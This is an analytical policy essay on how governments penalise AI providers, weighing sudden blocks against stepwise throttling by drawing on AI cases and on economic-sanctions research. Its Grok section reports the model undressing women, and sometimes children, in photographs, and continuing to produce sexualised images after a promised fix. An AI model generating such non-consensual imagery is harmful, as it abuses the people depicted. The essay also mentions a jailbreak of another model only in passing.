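This restriction is the closest of these cases to a middle option. DeepSeek lost potential new customers, but existing customers kept the service. The restriction also lasted longer than any of the full blocks that governments later lifted, as one would expect if a mild penalty gives a company less reason to hurry. But DeepSeek was cooperating from the start, and the regulator needed time to investigate, so the delay may have had little to do with the penalty.

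DeepSeek was less cooperative in Italy during the same few weeks. When the Garante, the Italian regulator, asked similar questions that January, the company replied that it didn't operate there and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante ordered a block within days.

### Grok's sexualised images

Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, an AI model developed by X's owner, xAI, to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. On 9 January, X limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. Critics saw this as charging for the abuse rather than stopping it.

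Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. Malaysia had already sent the company two notices and considered the company's answers inadequate because they relied on users to report abuse. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January that could have led to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or, with a court's approval, a block.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, for any user, paying or not. The Philippines went ahead with a block after that announcement and lifted it about six days later, when xAI promised further changes to its image tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, on condition that the problem didn't return.

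X made its main change while several governments were pressing it at once, and Britain got the same change without blocking anything, so the three blocks should not be counted as successes. People could also easily avoid the blocks by using a VPN or by talking to Grok through X, which stayed open. The blocks may have mattered mostly as a sign that larger markets could do the same.

The change also didn't fully work. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement found that it still produced sexualised images in response to many of their requests, even when they told it that the people shown hadn't consented. The governments had restored access largely because of the company's assurances.

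### The cases compared

| Case | Demand | Notice | Restriction | Days until lifted | Condition for lifting | What the provider changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Stop unlawful use of personal data | None | Italian users shut out | 28 | Published list of measures | Privacy information, training opt-out, age question |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Obey privacy law | About two weeks | No new downloads | 72 | Corrected data practices | Korean privacy policy, limits on data transfers |
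| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Stop sexualised images of real people | Days | Block | 22 | Written commitments, continued supervision | Limits on editing images |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Same | Eight days from first notice | Block | 12 | Safety measures in place | Same |
| Grok, Philippines, 2026 | Same | Little | Block | About 6 | Promise to change image tools | Same, with further changes promised |
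| Grok, Britain, 2026 | Same | Days | None, but a fine or block possible | – | – | Same |
| Fable 5, United States, 2026 | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw, then bar foreigners | Hours | Off worldwide | 19 | Unpublished | New classifier, more government access |
| Mythos 5, United States, 2026 | Bar foreigners | Hours | Off worldwide | 14 for about 100 US institutions | Unpublished | Access limited to approved users |

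Each provider made changes within weeks, but the changes were small compared with the service at stake. OpenAI added forms and notices, xAI limited one feature, and Anthropic adjusted a filter. None had to permanently withdraw a model or stop developing the next one. These cases suggest that an AI provider will quickly fix a narrow fault to restore a valuable service, but they don't show what a provider would do if the fix cost more than the market was worth.

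The length of an outage is a poor measure of how much pressure a penalty put on the provider, because it includes the time the regulator took to investigate, negotiate and decide. OpenAI returned about two and a half weeks after the Garante published its conditions, while Anthropic spent about as long finding out what its conditions were. A public standard might have shortened the American outage without reducing security.

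Every case in the table also involves a provider that wanted to stay in the market. DeepSeek's reply to Italy shows that some providers don't want to stay, or don't want to enough to comply.

These cases can't show whether gradual penalties would have worked better, because no government tried them. The American government escalated from a request to a worldwide shutdown in under a day, and acted gradually only when lifting the restrictions. South Korea restricted only downloads, but never threatened a fixed series of harsher steps. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes an American bill that would require the largest AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. The bill is the closest thing to a legal basis for throttling, but it is meant to contain a dangerous model, not to pressure a company that refuses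 to comply.

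## Does raising a penalty step by step work better than imposing it at once?

Governments have restricted AI providers too few times, and too suddenly, to show whether a penalty works better in steps or all at once. They have a much longer record of imposing economic sanctions on each other, cutting trade, finance or aid to make another state change its policy. The best-known advice from that record is to start with the heaviest sanctions available. The data behind this advice don't really test it, but they do suggest that the target of any slow penalty uses the time to adapt.

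### The case for hitting hard at once

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Because some cases had several targets or phases, they scored 204 outcomes. They scored each outcome from 1 to 4 for how far the sender (the country imposing the sanctions) got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an outcome as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. By that standard, 70 of the 204 outcomes (34%) were successes.

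A sender that got part of what it wanted (3), with a modest contribution from sanctions (3), scores 9 and counts as a success, while one that got everything (4), mostly for other reasons (2), scores 8 and counts as a failure. Many of the 70 successes are therefore partial victories, and a stricter judge would find fewer. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the cases in an earlier edition and accepted only 5% as successes, according to *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003).

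Sanctions succeeded 51% of the time when the sender wanted something modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, but only about 30% of the time when it wanted a major change, such as a new government. For an AI provider, an order to publish a privacy notice is closer to a modest demand, and an order to withdraw its best model is closer to a major one.

Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments imposing sanctions to "Slam the Hammer, Don't Turn the Screw", because slow pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers, make new alliances and rally its people, while support for the sanctions fades in the country that imposed them. Their main evidence is that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, against 1.6% for failures (excluding Iraq, whose losses were extreme), and lasted an average of 4.4 years, against 8.4 for failures.

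Neither figure compares sudden sanctions with gradual ones, because expensive sanctions can build up slowly and mild ones can be imposed all at once. The figures on duration are especially weak evidence because governments don't like to admit defeat, so failing sanctions can stay in force for decades. Hufbauer and colleagues accept that causation between length and failure runs both ways. They also note that disputes between friendly countries tend to be short and successful anyway, and that cases in which another major power helped the target lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for the rest.

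Some individual cases look like failures of gradualism. In 1988 the United States tried to force out Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, with sanctions that it imposed in increments and then weakened with exemptions to protect Panama's economy. Noriega stayed until the United States used military force. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, a review of the research, blames gradual escalation for two larger failures, the League of Nations' response to Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 and the Western sanctions on Russia between 2014 and 2022, which gave Russia eight years to rearrange its supply chains. The early rounds helped Russia withstand the later ones. Itskhoki and Ribakova note in *The Economics of Sanctions* that official Russian statistics showed only a moderate contraction despite the huge scale of the sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

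But these gradual sanctions also had gaps. Those on Panama had exemptions, those on Italy left out oil, and Russia could trade through China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The same gaps would also have weakened sanctions imposed all at once.

Sudden, severe penalties can also fail. In 1990 the United Nations imposed an almost total embargo on Iraq soon after it invaded Kuwait. An article in The Washington Post that December, by three of the four researchers behind *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, predicted that the embargo would work. It halved Iraq's economy, but Saddam Hussein gave up none of Kuwait until an American-led army drove Iraqi forces out. *How not to sanction* (Drezner, 2022) concludes that high costs are necessary for sanctions to succeed but far from sufficient. Governments do worst when they concentrate on causing pain and never say clearly what they want. That was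 part of the problem with the order against Fable 5, which was about as sudden as a penalty can be and came with at least three different explanations.

### What the target does in the meantime

A made-up example shows how adaptation affects the two approaches. Suppose an AI provider earns 100 a month in a country. A penalty raised step by step takes 10 in the first month, then 20, 40 and 80, while a penalty imposed at once takes 80 every month. Each month, the provider also moves a fifth of its still-exposed business out of the government's reach, perhaps by billing customers from abroad and helping them connect through a VPN.

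| Month | Ladder, no adaptation | Ladder, with adaptation | Immediate, no adaptation | Immediate, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 80 | 64 |
| 3 | 40 | 26 | 80 | 51 |
| 4 | 80 | 41 | 80 | 41 |
| Total | 150 | 93 | 320 | 236 |

Adaptation by the provider weakens the stepwise penalty by 38% and the immediate penalty by 26%. The stepwise penalty loses more because its heaviest step comes last, when the government can reach only about half of the provider's original revenue.

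But most of the gap between 93 and 236 arises because the ladder is a milder penalty, not because the provider adapts. A flat penalty of 37.5 a month is a fairer comparison, since it also adds up to 150 before adaptation. Under that penalty, the provider still loses 111 after adapting. Saving the heaviest step for last therefore reduces the provider's loss by about 18, or a sixth.

Adaptation can also delay compliance. Suppose the government wants the provider to switch off a feature that earns it 30 a month, and the provider will comply once a month's penalty would cost it more than that. Without adaptation, it complies in the third month, when the penalty reaches 40. Adapting reduces the third month's cost to 26, so the provider waits until the fourth. The immediate penalty makes refusal more expensive than compliance from the start.

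Steps needn't be this slow. With a ladder set at 40 in the first month and 80 in each of the next three, the provider loses 196 after adaptation, which is 83% of its loss under the immediate penalty. The government gives up fairly little pressure in exchange for a milder first month. It gives up more with a full month's warning and no penalty. If the provider starts adapting as soon as it hears the warning, it loses only 156 over the following three months with the penalty set at 80. Turkey gives game platforms at least 90 days, which is a long time for a company that can move quickly. But without any notice, a company can't comply before the penalty starts.

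The order of the measures may matter as well as their size. Iacoviello cites work by Bayer, Gilch and Saidi (2025), who found that trade sanctions worked better when financial sanctions came first, presumably because losing credit hurts quickly and credit is hard to replace. For an AI provider, a comparable first step might be to stop local banks from processing payments for new subscriptions. Cutting bandwidth first would do little harm to the provider of a text chatbot and would give it months of warning.

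The monthly rate of one fifth is an assumption, and real rates must vary a lot. A provider can change its billing in days but may need years to replace a data centre. In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, Kilcrease (2026) reviewed 20 cases of American economic pressure for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Kilcrease considers adaptation inevitable and thinks planners should allow for it from the start. Efforts to deny a country technology were particularly likely to backfire over time, because they encouraged the target to develop its own.

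### The case for steps

People who favour raising a penalty in steps argue that a government should apply some pressure, watch what the target does and adjust, because nobody knows in advance how much pain the target will put up with. Kilcrease describes economic pressure as a campaign that a government keeps recalibrating as the target, the markets and the wider politics change. Too little pressure has no political effect, while too much can harden the target's resolve or seriously harm civilians.

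A sender that cuts off everything at once also has nothing left to threaten. Even Hufbauer and colleagues, who recommend imposing sanctions all at once, say the United States has little economic leverage left over Iran and North Korea because it long ago ended almost all trade with them. Kilcrease suggests that a government could increase its leverage by relaxing some sanctions, since the target would then have something to lose. Similarly, a government that blocks an AI service on the first day can still offer to lift the block, but it can't make things any worse for the company.

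Theories of how to regulate companies support much the same conclusion through different reasoning. In 1992 the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an "enforcement pyramid". Persuasion, which a regulator uses most often, forms the wide base. Warnings, fines and prosecution come next, in that order, and the loss of the company's licence is at the narrow top. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate, and comes back down when it does.

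They argue that companies break rules for different reasons. Some misunderstand the rule or lack the skill to follow it, and others profit from breaking it. A regulator usually can't tell them apart at first. If it begins with heavy punishment, it wastes effort on companies that would have complied after a phone call and makes them less willing to cooperate next time. If it only ever persuades, the companies that profit from breaking the rule ignore it. Starting gently and escalating lets the regulator tell the two groups apart. The mild steps need the harsh ones above them, because a company takes a warning more seriously when it knows what could follow. The regulator also needs the mild steps, because if it can only close a company down, it will hardly ever dare to do so.

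The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied why some communities manage shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation water well for centuries while others ruin them. She found that the lasting communities typically used graduated sanctions. First-time offenders paid a small penalty, which grew if the offence was serious or repeated. A small fine shows the offender that someone noticed and reassures everyone else that they aren't fools for following the rules, without driving out a neighbour who took extra water in a desperate year.

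Neither theory came from an experiment that compared stepwise penalties with a full penalty imposed at once. Ostrom's lasting communities also had other things in common, such as a say in making the rules and neighbours who watched each other, so it is hard to know how much the graduated sanctions contributed on their own. A foreign AI provider has much weaker ties to the government that penalises it than the members of those communities had to each other. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) includes graduated sanctions in a design for a shared knowledge base run by AI agents, but its simulation of 100 agents never used them. Johnson notes that an agent with no memory of its last penalty can't learn from it. Companies can remember past penalties, so they might learn from a mild first step.

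Providers mainly learn from a step-by-step penalty whether the government is serious. If compliance is a one-time expense, such as building an age check, refusing under the ladder in the table will cost the provider 93 over the four months. After the first month only 83 of that is still to come, then 67, then 41. A provider that knew the whole sequence and believed in it would therefore comply on the first day or not at all. If it gives way in the third month, it must have learned something by then, most likely that the threat was real or that the slowdown hurt more than it had expected.

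There is some evidence of this kind of learning. Elizabeth DeSombre studied American sanctions over other countries' environmental rules. According to Drezner's 2003 paper, in many cases the target gave way within days of the sanctions starting, once it realised the United States wasn't bluffing. A milder first sanction might have convinced the target as well, although the speed may also have depended on how much the sanctions hurt.

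Raising a penalty in steps also reduces the harm done by a regulator's mistakes. If the regulator discovers after a month that it misread the evidence, an innocent provider will have lost 10 under the graduated penalty, compared with 80 under the immediate one. This matters more for AI than for most industries because the facts are often in dispute at the start, as they were over Fable 5.

### The threats that worked

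Sanctions may succeed more often than the 34% suggests, because in the easiest successes the target concedes before any sanctions are imposed. A target that would rather concede than be sanctioned should do so as soon as it hears a believable threat, so sanctions fall mostly on targets that doubted the threat or cared too much about the issue to yield. Studying only imposed sanctions therefore creates selection bias toward the hard cases. In the 1990 edition of the study by Hufbauer and colleagues, only five of the 116 cases ended at the threat stage.

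Threats are difficult to count because governments often make them in private. In 2003 Drezner avoided this problem by studying 195 disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection. In these areas American law requires officials to take formal steps before imposing sanctions, so the threats are on record. Drezner counted a dispute as a success if the other country made a significant concession and carried it out.

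| Dispute | Ended with a threat | Of these, successful | Sanctions imposed | Of these, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environment | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The difference between 67% and 42% is very unlikely to be chance, though for trade disputes alone it could be. The comparison slightly overstates how well threats work, because a threat that failed and led to sanctions is counted only as a case of imposed sanctions. Across all 195 disputes, the threat alone was enough in 90, or 46%. In 45, the United States got no significant concession but didn't impose sanctions. It imposed them in the other 60 and succeeded in 25. So 78% of all the successes came before any sanctions began.

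*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a much larger dataset, TIES, with 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. The success rate is 27% if only concessions by the target count as success and every case with an unknown or unfinished outcome counts as a failure. It rises to 56% if negotiated settlements also count and the unknown and unfinished cases are left out. On that broader definition, 45% of the successes came at the threat stage. This share is lower than in Drezner's data, possibly because TIES includes sanctions that came without warning, as well as disputes over security and human rights.

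Both datasets support the idea that much of a penalty's effect comes before it starts. That gives a government a reason to publish a penalty ladder in advance and to make the later steps heavy. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) used TIES and found that threats worked much better when the threatened sanctions would cost the target more. If companies respond in the same way, they will react to the later steps as well as the current one. Facebook seems to have done this in Turkey when it gave way the day before the advertising ban.

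The evidence that threats work is stronger, however, than the evidence for the usual explanation of why they work. If targets calculate what the sender will do, threats should succeed more often when the sanctions would cost the sender little and when the sender cares a lot about the issue. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) tested these and related predictions on TIES and found no support for them. The two sides seemed to pay very little attention to each other. Morgan and Kobayashi suggest studying how officials enforce sanctions and how individual businesses adjust to them. If they are right, a company may not interpret a carefully planned ladder of penalties as its designers intended.

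TIES also can't show whether gradual sanctions work better than immediate ones. It records when a threat was made, when sanctions began and roughly what they cost, but not whether the sender raised them in stages. Even if it did, a comparison could mislead, because governments don't choose their approach at random. A government may escalate slowly because its ministers disagree or because it fears the cost, and the target may hold out because it sees that hesitation. In 2014, Western governments added sanctions on Russia as events unfolded, without a fixed sequence, and Russia could reasonably doubt how far they would go. When the steps are written into law, the target knows from the beginning what the next one will be and when it will come. The failures of improvised escalation are therefore only weak evidence against gradual penalties set by law.

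### Do companies behave like states?

Unlike a state, a company can leave, which limits what any penalty can achieve. Suppose the provider in the example spends 70 a month to serve the country, so that its profit is 30. If it leaves, it loses only that 30 a month. A penalty of 80 therefore puts no more pressure on it than one of 40, and a demand that would cost it more than 30 a month will fail however large the penalty. Google had already stopped selling advertising in Russia when its videos slowed down, so the most a penalty could make it lose there was close to zero.

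When compliance takes time, the risk that a provider will leave the country strengthens the case for raising the penalty in steps. Say the provider is willing to build the age check but needs three months, and the penalty continues until the check is ready. Leaving adaptation aside, the ladder would take 70 over that time, leaving the provider a profit of 20. The immediate penalty would take 240, leaving it a loss of 150. The provider might sensibly close its service in the country, even though it had been willing to comply. A government can avoid this without a ladder by suspending the penalty once the company has made a serious start, as Turkey did when Facebook began appointing a representative.

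Companies may give in more easily than states in some ways. A dictator can pass the cost of sanctions on to the population, which probably helps explain why sanctions succeeded 28% of the time against autocracies and 47% against democracies in the data of Hufbauer and colleagues. A company's managers answer to shareholders, who want profits and can compare the cost of complying with the cost of refusing. Managers can't ask citizens to make sacrifices for the nation, although a company's home government might intervene on its behalf.

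But the shareholders own a worldwide business, and they may prefer to lose one market if giving way there would invite a dozen other governments to make the same demand. In most sanctions cases, the country imposing the sanctions was also far larger than its target, with a typical economy about 105 times the size. By contrast, if an AI provider earns 1% of its revenue in a country, even a complete block costs it only that 1%. Success rates drawn largely from big countries pressuring small ones therefore probably overstate what a medium-sized country could get from a global AI provider. They are a better guide for the United States, where several of the leading providers have their headquarters, staff and many of their customers.

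The trade, labour and environmental disputes in Drezner's 2003 data are the state cases most similar to penalties on AI providers and platforms, because the United States was asking for changes to specific rules rather than surrender. But the targets were governments, which couldn't close their operations and go elsewhere as a company can.

Adaptation may also work differently for a company because its customers adapt too. In the example, the provider protected a fifth of its remaining revenue every month. Customers who use a VPN to get round the penalty help protect that revenue, but those who switch to a rival add to the provider's losses. A business that uses an AI model through a programming interface can often switch to another provider's model with some rewriting and testing.

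If the ladder is published, business customers can also see the penalties coming. A hospital that learns in January that its AI provider could face severe throttling in April has good reason to start looking for another provider immediately. If the announcement alone drove away a tenth of the provider's revenue, it would cost the company 10 a month, as much as the first step in the table, before the government had slowed its service at all. That would add pressure early, when a ladder is otherwise weakest. It would also make the penalty harder to reverse, because restoring the provider's speed wouldn't necessarily bring back the customers who had left.

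## How can a government make both its threat and its promise to stop believable?

A threat gives a company a reason to comply only if the company believes that complying will spare it the penalty. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) traces this point to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1966 that "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only with the implicit assurance "And if you stop I won't".

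The criminals behind the WannaCry computer virus neglected the promise to stop. In May 2017 the virus encrypted the files on about 230,000 computers, and the attackers demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. After a week only about 300 victims had paid, according to Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025). The victims had no reason to doubt the threat, since they had already lost their files, but the attackers made little effort to restore the files of people who paid. Some victims presumably also had backups.

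### A simple model

A small change to the first section's formula brings out the role of the promise. Let *L* be the company's loss from a penalty, *C* the cost of complying, *p* the chance that the government punishes refusal, and *q* the chance that compliance ends the penalty. Complying pays if it costs less on average than refusing, even counting the risk that the penalty continues anyway:

*C* + (1 − *q*)*L* < *pL*, which is the same as *C* < (*p* + *q* − 1)*L*.

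Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 40 and *p* is 0.8. The company then complies if *q* is above 0.6 and refuses if it is below. When *q* is 0.7, complying is worth up to 50 to the company, so it complies. If *q* falls to 0.5, complying is worth only 30, so the company refuses even though the threat has not changed.

A harsher penalty can make up for a weak promise, but only if *p* and *q* add up to more than 1. At a *q* of 0.5, the government could still get compliance by raising *L* from 100 to 134, though this would harm users more.

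Giving in may also invite further demands. If *F* is their expected cost, the company complies only if *C* + *F* is less than (*p* + *q* − 1)*L*. At a *q* of 0.7, *F* can be just under 10 at most. A 30% chance of a second demand that also costs 40 makes *F* equal to 12, so the company refuses. Facebook faced a second demand in Vietnam. Automatic reversal can bring *q* close to 1, but the government can still issue another order the next day.

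### The assurance dilemma

Pauly argues that when governments make their threat more believable, they often make their promise to stop less believable, and calls this the assurance dilemma. Suppose the government in the example takes steps that raise *p* from 0.8 to 0.95 but lower *q* from 0.7 to 0.4. Complying is now worth 35 to the company instead of 50, so a company that would have complied refuses.

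This can happen when a government attaches a single penalty to several demands. Say a regulator wants an AI provider to add an age check, which would cost it 20, and to withdraw a model, which would cost it 60. With one penalty of 100 for both, a *p* of 0.8 and a *q* of 0.7, complying would cost the provider 80 but reduce its expected penalty by only 50, so it does neither. If the regulator instead sets a separate penalty of 50 for each demand, meeting either one reduces the expected penalty by 25. The provider then adds the age check but keeps the model.

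A government can also lose control of its penalty when it recruits allies to strengthen its threat. Other ministries, a legislature or foreign governments may each have their own grievances and means of punishing. A telecoms regulator that enlists the privacy authority and the security service can hurt a provider in more ways, but it can't promise that they will stop when it does.

Compliance may even give the government new reasons to punish. A provider that opens its records to prove that it has fixed one fault may expose others. Pauly proposes that the government show the target what it already knows, so that the target has less to lose by admitting it. The United States and Britain did this with Libya in 2003, sharing intelligence about its secret nuclear purchases, and Libya gave up its weapons programme. Eight years later, American and British air forces helped to overthrow its leader,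 Muammar Qaddafi, which gave others reason to distrust similar deals.

### Iran's nuclear programme

Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear programmes with threats. Fifteen won some concession, often a temporary one. Of the four countries Pauly examines closely, Iran is the fullest example.

France, Germany and Britain negotiated with Iran from 2003 to 2005 without the United States. Iran had little reason to think that a deal with the Europeans would restrain the Americans, and the talks failed. Sanctions then became much harsher, and Iran's economy shrank by 9% between 2012 and 2014.

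The Obama administration tried to make its promise believable as well as its threat. It limited the talks to the nuclear programme, leaving out missiles and terrorism, and the deal's annexes listed who would get relief from which sanctions. It agreed with Congress on a law under which opponents would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop the deal. It also tried to convince Iran that Israel wouldn't attack alone, and it didn't insist that Iran confess to past weapons work the US already knew about. In July 2015 Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to ship out nearly all its enriched uranium.

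The Trump administration left the deal in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. By 2020 Iran's oil exports had fallen to less than half the level at which it had made concessions before, but this time it expanded its enrichment. Pauly treats this as close to a natural experiment, because Iran faced more pain with less assurance and made no concession. The comparison wasn't clean, because the United States had also gone from one demand to twelve, so *C* had risen while *q* fell.

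The case also includes evidence against the theory. In 2003, just after the United States invaded Iraq, Iran scaled back its secret weapons work without any assurance. Pauly accepts that the assurance dilemma fails this test. The model can accommodate it, since an enormous *L* makes even a poor promise worth accepting, but that flexibility is also a weakness because one can explain any refusal afterward by supposing that *q* was low. Pauly guards against this by using documents and interviews to establish what leaders believed when they decided.

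When the Biden administration tried to revive the nuclear deal in 2021, Iran wanted a written commitment that no later American government would leave it. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". An AI provider has the same problem when a minister who may be out of office next year promises to lift a penalty. A promise in a statute is safer, but the next parliament can amend it.

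Even a government that keeps its promise may struggle to deliver relief. American officials had encouraged the belief that Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces, were involved in every part of its economy, to scare off even legal business. Many foreign companies remained wary after the sanctions ended. If a regulator slows down a chatbot and also warns businesses away from it, some will probably stay away after the slowdown ends.

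### Does a reputation for restraint help?

Cebul and colleagues used a nationally representative survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018 to test what makes a promise believable. Respondents had to advise the US government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the US recognise its claim to some islands that Japan controls, and threatened to provoke American forces in the area if the US refused.

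The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others read that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 deal to divide another group of islands with Vietnam, and others read that China had pressed Vietnam for more after making the deal.

| Change in the story | Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | Belief in the assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
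|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier deal | No detectable effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

As the assurance dilemma predicts, greater power made China's threat more believable and its promise less so. But the effect on the threat was about twice as large, so respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China. Cebul and colleagues note that respondents were unsure at the start whether China would carry out its threat, and they think the effect on the promise could be larger than the effect on the threat for a country whose threats everyone already believes.

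A record of keeping deals made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, without weakening the threat. This result is more useful to a regulator, because if it restores a company's service promptly and makes no new demand, the next company should find its promise easier to believe. The effects were modest, though, and the respondents were members of the public, not executives with a business to protect. On assurance, respondents were asked whether China would challenge American forces later even if it got the islands, so their answers reflect fear of further demands, *F*, more than doubt that an existing penalty would end.

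Cebul and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, that assurances matter most when the next demand is likely to resemble the current one. This is true of many orders to AI providers, because a company that has filtered its chatbot's answers on one subject has shown the government that it can filter them on another.

### Snapback

The UN Security Council built an automatic penalty into the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Its members unanimously adopted the resolution that opened the way to lifting UN sanctions on the country, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Ordinarily, any of the five permanent members could have vetoed an attempt to bring the sanctions back, but the drafters deliberately prevented this, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear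 non-proliferation treaty*.

Once a participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned, a mechanism diplomats call snapback. Because the vote was on continuing the relief, a veto could restore the sanctions but couldn't block them.

France, Germany and Britain triggered the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. Iran had been breaking the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal since 2019, the year after the United States left. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the three governments offered to postpone the deadline for the sanctions' return if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Iran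 said it had made workable proposals of its own.

On 19 September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue Iran's sanctions relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China then tried and failed to get a six-month delay, according to Nichols (2025), *United Nations arms embargo, other sanctions reimposed on Iran*. The sanctions returned at the end of the month, and the UN put 43 people and 78 organisations back on its list, according to AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran*.

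Snapback succeeded in making punishment nearly certain. Once the Europeans had triggered it, *p* was close to 1, yet Iran still didn't meet their conditions. With *p* at 1, a target complies if *C* is less than *qL*, so there are several possible explanations, and one case isn't enough to choose between them. The demands may have asked too much of Iran. The UN sanctions may have added little to the American ones already in force. Or Iran, which had seen the United States abandon the deal and had fought a 12-day war with Israel that June, may have expected more punishment whatever it did.

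Snapback was automatic only after someone chose to start it. Britain's representative said a participant that believed there had been a serious breach needed only to notify the Council. No court or inspector had to agree, although inspectors' reports documented Iran's breaches. The rule also left unclear who counted as a participant. The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen Council members rejected the attempt as invalid and the UN didn't restore the sanctions, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. In 2025 the UN restored the sanctions despite Iran's argument, described in IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*, that the Europeans had also lost their right to trigger snapback and had skipped the deal's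 dispute procedure.

The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* notes that the power to trigger snapback was due to expire in October 2025. An expiry date should reassure a target that the threat won't last forever, but it also gives the governments making the threat a reason to act before they lose the option. After the sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend a recent agreement with the inspectors, so the penalty made Iran's compliance harder to check.

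Snapback makes it less risky to lift a penalty on an AI provider. A regulator that can restore a slowdown within days can end it when the provider makes a serious start on complying, before it has met every demand. But the provider remains exposed to the penalty's return. Snapback also protected only one side against the other's breaches. It punished Iran's breaches, but it could not make the United States resume the sanctions relief it had withdrawn in 2018.

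### Who should decide that the penalty ends?

The table starts with the company that refused, for which *L* is 100, *C* is 40, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5. The other values of *p* and *q* are guesses at each design's effects, chosen to show how those effects combine.

| Design | *p* | *q* | Complying is worth | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide everything | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 | Refuses |
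| Fixed schedule, new law needed to lift the penalty | 0.95 | 0.4 | 35 | Refuses |
| Fixed schedule, penalty lifts automatically | 0.95 | 0.8 | 75 | Complies |
| Court approves each step and decides when to stop | 0.7 | 0.75 | 45 | Complies |
| Independent verifier decides whether the company complied | 0.8 | 0.8 | 60 | Complies |
| Officials decide, but waive 30 in past fines | 0.8 | 0.5 | 60 | Complies |

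A fixed schedule raises *p* because a minister who would hesitate to slow a popular chatbot no longer has to choose to do it. Its effect on *q* depends on how the penalty ends. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia, which made the threat firmer and the promise weaker. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, instead recommends sanctions that expire after a set time and an office whose only job is to lift them. Expiry is also easier politically because no politician has to vote to "reward" an unpopular target.

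Requiring court approval weakens the threat, because a judge may refuse or take weeks to decide. A company might still be more likely to comply if it trusts the judge to end the penalty on time. That trust depends on the judge's independence. Where judges approve almost every government request, court approval delays the penalty somewhat but gives the company very little assurance that it will end on time.

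An independent verifier helps most when the government has a motive to deny that the company has complied. But the company has to let the verifier see its systems, and may fear what else the verifier will find. A government could limit the verifier to reporting whether the company has met the demand, and any serious dangers it finds.

Waiving past fines makes complying cheaper, as Turkey's 75% discount did for social networks, but only if the company expected to have to pay them. It doesn't change *p* or *q*. A waiver can also rule out a later fine like the one Italy imposed on OpenAI.

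The best design, where possible, is a penalty that ends automatically once the company complies. Suppose a government orders app stores to reject any version of a chatbot app without parental controls. When the company releases a version with them, the order no longer affects it, and no official has to certify anything. A slowdown of the whole service can't end this way, because internet providers can't tell whether the company has complied.

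### When the automatic rule is wrong

Honest errors can weaken a promise to stop as badly as bad faith does, because automatic penalties also apply when a test is wrong. Imagine that a regulator tests a chatbot every week, and that each test has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a provider that complies. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%. If a false alarm brought the full penalty, *q* could be no higher than 0.59, and complying would be worth only 39 to the company in the example, so it would refuse.

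Requiring a second failed test before any penalty would reduce the yearly risk to about 0.5% if the errors were independent. They often wouldn't be, because a badly worded question would probably give the wrong result both times. Someone should therefore review the evidence before the penalty starts, although this makes the rule a little less automatic.

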